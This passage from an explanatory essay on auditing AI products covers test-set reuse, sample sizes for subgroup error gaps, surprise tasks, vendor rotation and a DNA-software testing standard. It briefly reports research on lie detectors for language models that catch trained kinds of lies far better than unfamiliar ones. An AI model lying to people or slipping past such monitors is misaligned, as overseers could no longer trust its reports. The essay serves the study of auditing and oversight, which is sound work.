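Dwork and colleagues propose a remedy called Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls the developer's access to the test set. The developer submits a result from the training data, such as 80% accuracy. If accuracy on the test set is close to that, within about four percentage points in the experiment, the algorithm confirms the result. If not, it returns the test accuracy with random noise added. A confirmation reveals very little about the test items, so the developer can submit a huge number of results. The test set stops being reliable only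 after too many results have failed the check, and the permitted number of failures grows roughly with the square of the number of test items. On the random data, Thresholdout prevented the false result of 63%. Another of their algorithms, SparseValidate, returns only yes or no and stops after a set number of failures.

An auditor can apply the same idea without special software by reporting rounded scores, limiting resubmissions and replacing items regularly. But these measures withhold information that a company could use to find the fault. Microsoft knew what to repair in 2018 because the auditors had published its error rate for each subgroup. A reasonable compromise is to use two sets of items, releasing detailed results on one and keeping the other for the retest.

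These remedies guard only against learning the test items, not against harm to people whom the test left out.

### What breadth costs

Some kinds of breadth are much more expensive than others. Suppose a product makes errors on 10% of one group and 5% of another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

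people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, smaller gaps are expensive to detect. Detecting 10% against 7.5% would take about 2,000 people per group.

The formula applies to the number of people rather than the number of photographs. CelebSET, the celebrity benchmark, has 20 photographs of each of the 20 people in a subgroup, or 400 per subgroup. If errors on two photographs of the same person have a correlation of 0.5, those 400 photographs provide only as much information as 400 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 38, independent ones.

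This table shows how the work grows with 430 people per group and one photograph of each:

| Audit | Groups | Tasks | Vendors | People to recruit | Results to collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1,720 | 5,160 |
| More vendors | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1,720 | 17,200 |
| More tasks | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1,720 | 25,800 |
| More groups | 16 | 1 | 3 | 6,880 | 20,640 |
| More of everything | 16 | 5 | 10 | 6,880 | 344,000 |

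An auditor can add vendors without recruiting more people, because the auditor can send the same photographs to every vendor. Adding groups means recruiting more people, and small groups are hard to recruit. If a group makes up 1% of the population, an auditor who recruited at random would need 43,000 people to find 430 of its members. An auditor with a little extra money will therefore usually get more breadth by adding vendors or tasks than by adding groups.

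Auditors can reuse photographs for a new task only if the photographs suit it. A portrait works for both gender classification and age estimation if the date it was taken and the person's birthday are known. Face recognition requires at least two photographs of each person, and a test of security cameras requires images from such cameras. A vendor may also keep the photographs it receives and train on them. Raji and colleagues add that collecting photographs of faces for an audit creates privacy risks, which are often greatest for the marginalized groups that a benchmark needs to include.

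A broader audit also makes more comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance. The largest audit in the table compares 15 groups with a reference group, on five tasks and for 10 vendors, which makes 750 comparisons. If there were no real gaps, about 38 of them would be significant at the 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 750 comparisons, this raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.99 and the number of people needed per group from 430 to about 1,280. With the same correction, the narrow audit's nine comparisons would need about 720 people per group. The largest audit therefore makes 83 times as many comparisons as the narrow one but needs less than twice as many people per group.

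An auditor can test fewer people by screening all 750 comparisons on a small sample and retesting only the 20 largest gaps on new people. The retest would take about 820 people from each group involved, though a small first sample may miss some real gaps. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) similarly recommends that scientists form hypotheses on one part of their data and confirm them on another before publishing.

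More data of the same kind cannot replace a missing measurement. Fitas (2026), in *The geometry of AI validation*, illustrates this with AI systems that write several programs and submit the one that scores best on automatic tests. Even if an auditor knew exactly how often one such system succeeds when it chooses among up to eight programs, its success rate when it chooses among 100 could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. The actual rate was 71.5%.

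Fitas also found a more efficient way to cover many cases at once. When simulated audits checked 500 programs chosen at random, the worst error across all search sizes from one to 100 was at most 14.3 percentage points in 95% of audits. Favoring high-scoring programs, which large searches are likely to select, reduced this to 6.0 points. For a larger model, it fell from 7.9 points to 4.8. The simulations used existing results on 82 programming tasks. The method works because every search size draws on the same pool of programs, and it would not help an auditor who has no data on a demographic group.

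### Drawing extra tasks at random

An auditor can broaden an audit by keeping a narrow, announced core and adding a few tasks that the company cannot predict. In the staffing example with competing tasks, if the auditor will test either gender or age with equal probability, the expected reward is 1.5 on each task instead of 3 on gender. The company then adds one engineer to each task, whereas under the announced audit of gender, it added four to gender and took two from age. Total staffing rises by two in both cases.

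The auditor does not have to test much. If there are 20 possible tasks and the auditor draws three at random, a vendor that neglects five of the 20 has a 60% chance of being tested on at least one of them. The main drawback is that the auditor must prepare 20 tests to use three. Vendors also become more familiar with each task once the auditor has used it.

None of the cases used this design, so the argument for it is mostly theoretical. There is some related evidence that testers also need unfamiliar material. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors for language models and scored them on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). With the most data and access, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on other kinds. More training examples sometimes made them worse on the other kinds. An auditor who tested such a detector only on the kind of lie it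 was trained on would have greatly overestimated how well it detects others.

Companies could reasonably object to being penalized for failing a test they did not know about. Raji, Xu and colleagues' argument for precise mandates is also an argument against surprise tests. An auditor can meet much of this objection by publishing all 20 tasks and the standard for each, and keeping secret only which tasks will be drawn. But the list would then set the new limit of the audit's scope.

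### Rotating the targets

An auditor can also test different vendors each year. If the auditor draws eight of 40 vendors at random every year, each vendor has a 67% chance of being tested at least once in five years. A fixed schedule would reach all 40 in that time, but a vendor that had just been tested would know it wouldn't be tested again for the next four years.

Rotation saves little work in a black-box audit, where the auditor can send the same photographs to all 40 vendors. It makes more sense when auditing each company takes weeks of interviews and document review, as in the European platform audits. Companies left out of the first face-analysis audit had large gaps, which is a reason to audit more than the same few companies but does not show that rotation would have closed those gaps.

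The objection to rotation is that a company tested once every five years has less reason to keep improving, and the auditor cannot follow its progress from year to year. Rotation may also remove the pressure companies feel when they are named alongside their rivals. Selecting direct competitors as a group would preserve some of that pressure.

### Adding an untested firm and task

A re-audit can repeat the original test and add a company and a task that the first audit left out. The audits of face analysis in 2018 and 2019 did this, so auditors have more direct experience with this design than with random draws or rotation. Its weakness in those audits was that nobody had measured the additions before.

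The remedy is to measure them during the first audit. Suppose an audited company's error gap falls from 30 points to 5, while the gap at an unaudited company falls from 30 to 20. The audit's estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(5 − 30) − (20 − 30) = −15 points.

The estimate assumes that the two companies would have improved equally without the audit. It will be too small if the unaudited company hears about the audit and fixes its product too.

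Adding one company and one task to the narrow audit in the table above raises the number of results from 5,160 to 13,760 per round, but requires no more people if the photographs suit both tasks. Adding several tasks would be better, because the results on a single task can be misleading. On CelebSET, Clarifai had smaller gaps than Microsoft and Amazon in detecting smiles and finding faces, but a larger gap in recognizing celebrities. Its smile detection was also right only 56% of the time, so the small gap on that task was not a sign of quality.

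This design is open to an ethical objection, because an auditor who finds a serious fault at the comparison company and keeps quiet to protect the experiment leaves people exposed to that fault. Warning the company privately and then publishing on a fixed date, as in *Gender Shades*, would limit how long people are exposed, but it would also shorten the comparison.

### Checking the process

Raji and colleagues support process audits with evidence from tax audits in Australia and Malaysia, where auditors examined companies' internal practices instead of only the documents they submitted. The companies later paid more of the tax they owed and felt less intimidated by the auditors. Raji and colleagues cite similar findings from employment and computer security, but it is uncertain how well results from these fields apply to AI.

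Some face-analysis products name the celebrity in a photograph, and the company has to choose which celebrities to include. Of the 10,000 on Clarifai's list, 74% were white, compared with 37% on an estimated version of Microsoft's list. Error rates on a benchmark of 80 very famous people would not show who was missing from these lists.

A process audit mainly requires access to the company's records and staff. A company may follow every required step and still sell a product that works badly. The audit also depends on the quality of its list of steps, and a recent study of software used in criminal cases shows how weak such a list can be.

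### A standard for DNA software

Crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to help judge whether a person's DNA is in a sample, often a mixture from several people. A laboratory has to test the software before using it in real cases, and a US standard, ASB 018 (2020), sets out what these tests should include. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treated the tests as audits and compared five public reports with the standard. It found that all five could pass as compliant, although none achieved everything the standard was meant to achieve.

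One reason is that the standard requires test samples to represent only three features: the number of people in the mixture, the proportions of their DNA and the total amount of DNA. Degraded DNA and genetic variants that contributors share appear in the standard's definitions but not in the requirement. Most of the laboratories left significantly degraded mixtures out of their main accuracy experiments. Only two of the five deliberately tested mixtures of DNA from relatives, which are common in real cases and more likely to produce false matches.

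The standard also calls for "sufficient" studies but doesn't give a number or require laboratories to justify one. One laboratory's main experiment used 40 five-person mixtures, and another's used 17. If each mixture counts as one independent test, a laboratory that saw no errors could rule out only error rates above about 16% with 17 mixtures, or above about 7% with 40.

Other requirements use verbs such as "address" and "consider", so laboratories can meet them with very little testing. For example, an analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to a sample, but two laboratories gave it the correct number in their tests, which an analyst in a real case would not know. At a laboratory where analysts estimated the number themselves, their estimates were too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software then missed several true contributors.

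These omissions matter because judges rely on the audits. In two federal cases, courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had established. None of the five reports set such a limit on sample types based on the errors it reported. In another case, a judge counted compliance with ASB 018 and similar standards in favor of admitting the evidence.

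The study does not show that the standard caused laboratories to test less. Three of the five audits were finished before it existed, and only one of the later two was presented as following it. A more cautious conclusion is that a minimum standard can make a limited scope look adequate, and so give laboratories little reason to test anything more. Jin and colleagues read the requirements as permissively as possible, which an official assessor might not do. They had only five reports, all on one product, though they would expect about 100 in the field. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses on such software.

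The recommendations would make the standard more specific without dictating every test. A laboratory would have to state in advance which samples it plans to analyze and what error rate it would accept, and the standard would specify who must carry out each step. Laboratories could still choose their own limits, even though some might object that fixed rules prevent sensible judgments about local casework. A defense lawyer could then check whether a laboratory had kept to its limits.

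### When to choose a narrow audit

A narrow audit is the better choice when a broad one would leave too few people in each group. With 1,720 people in four groups, an auditor has about an 80% chance of detecting a gap between error rates of 10% and 5%. With the same people in 16 groups, the chance falls to about 29%, even before correction for multiple comparisons. The broader audit would probably miss the gap, and the company could then cite the result as evidence that the product serves all 16 groups equally well.

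A narrow audit also makes sense when auditors already have good reason to suspect one serious harm and a few companies could fix it soon. Waiting for photographs that represent every group would prolong a harm that auditors can already measure. The case for a narrow audit is stronger if the law sets a precise standard, and stronger still if the likely fix would help with other tasks, as new and more varied training data might.

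A narrow audit is riskier if buyers, judges or officials will treat a pass as approval of the whole product. It is also riskier if the repair will change a score used for everyone, as in Amsterdam, because the audit may not cover the people the repair harms. If the budget allows only a narrow audit, the auditor should also measure a few neighboring groups and tasks before the company learns the results. If existing test items cover them, this takes only some extra queries.
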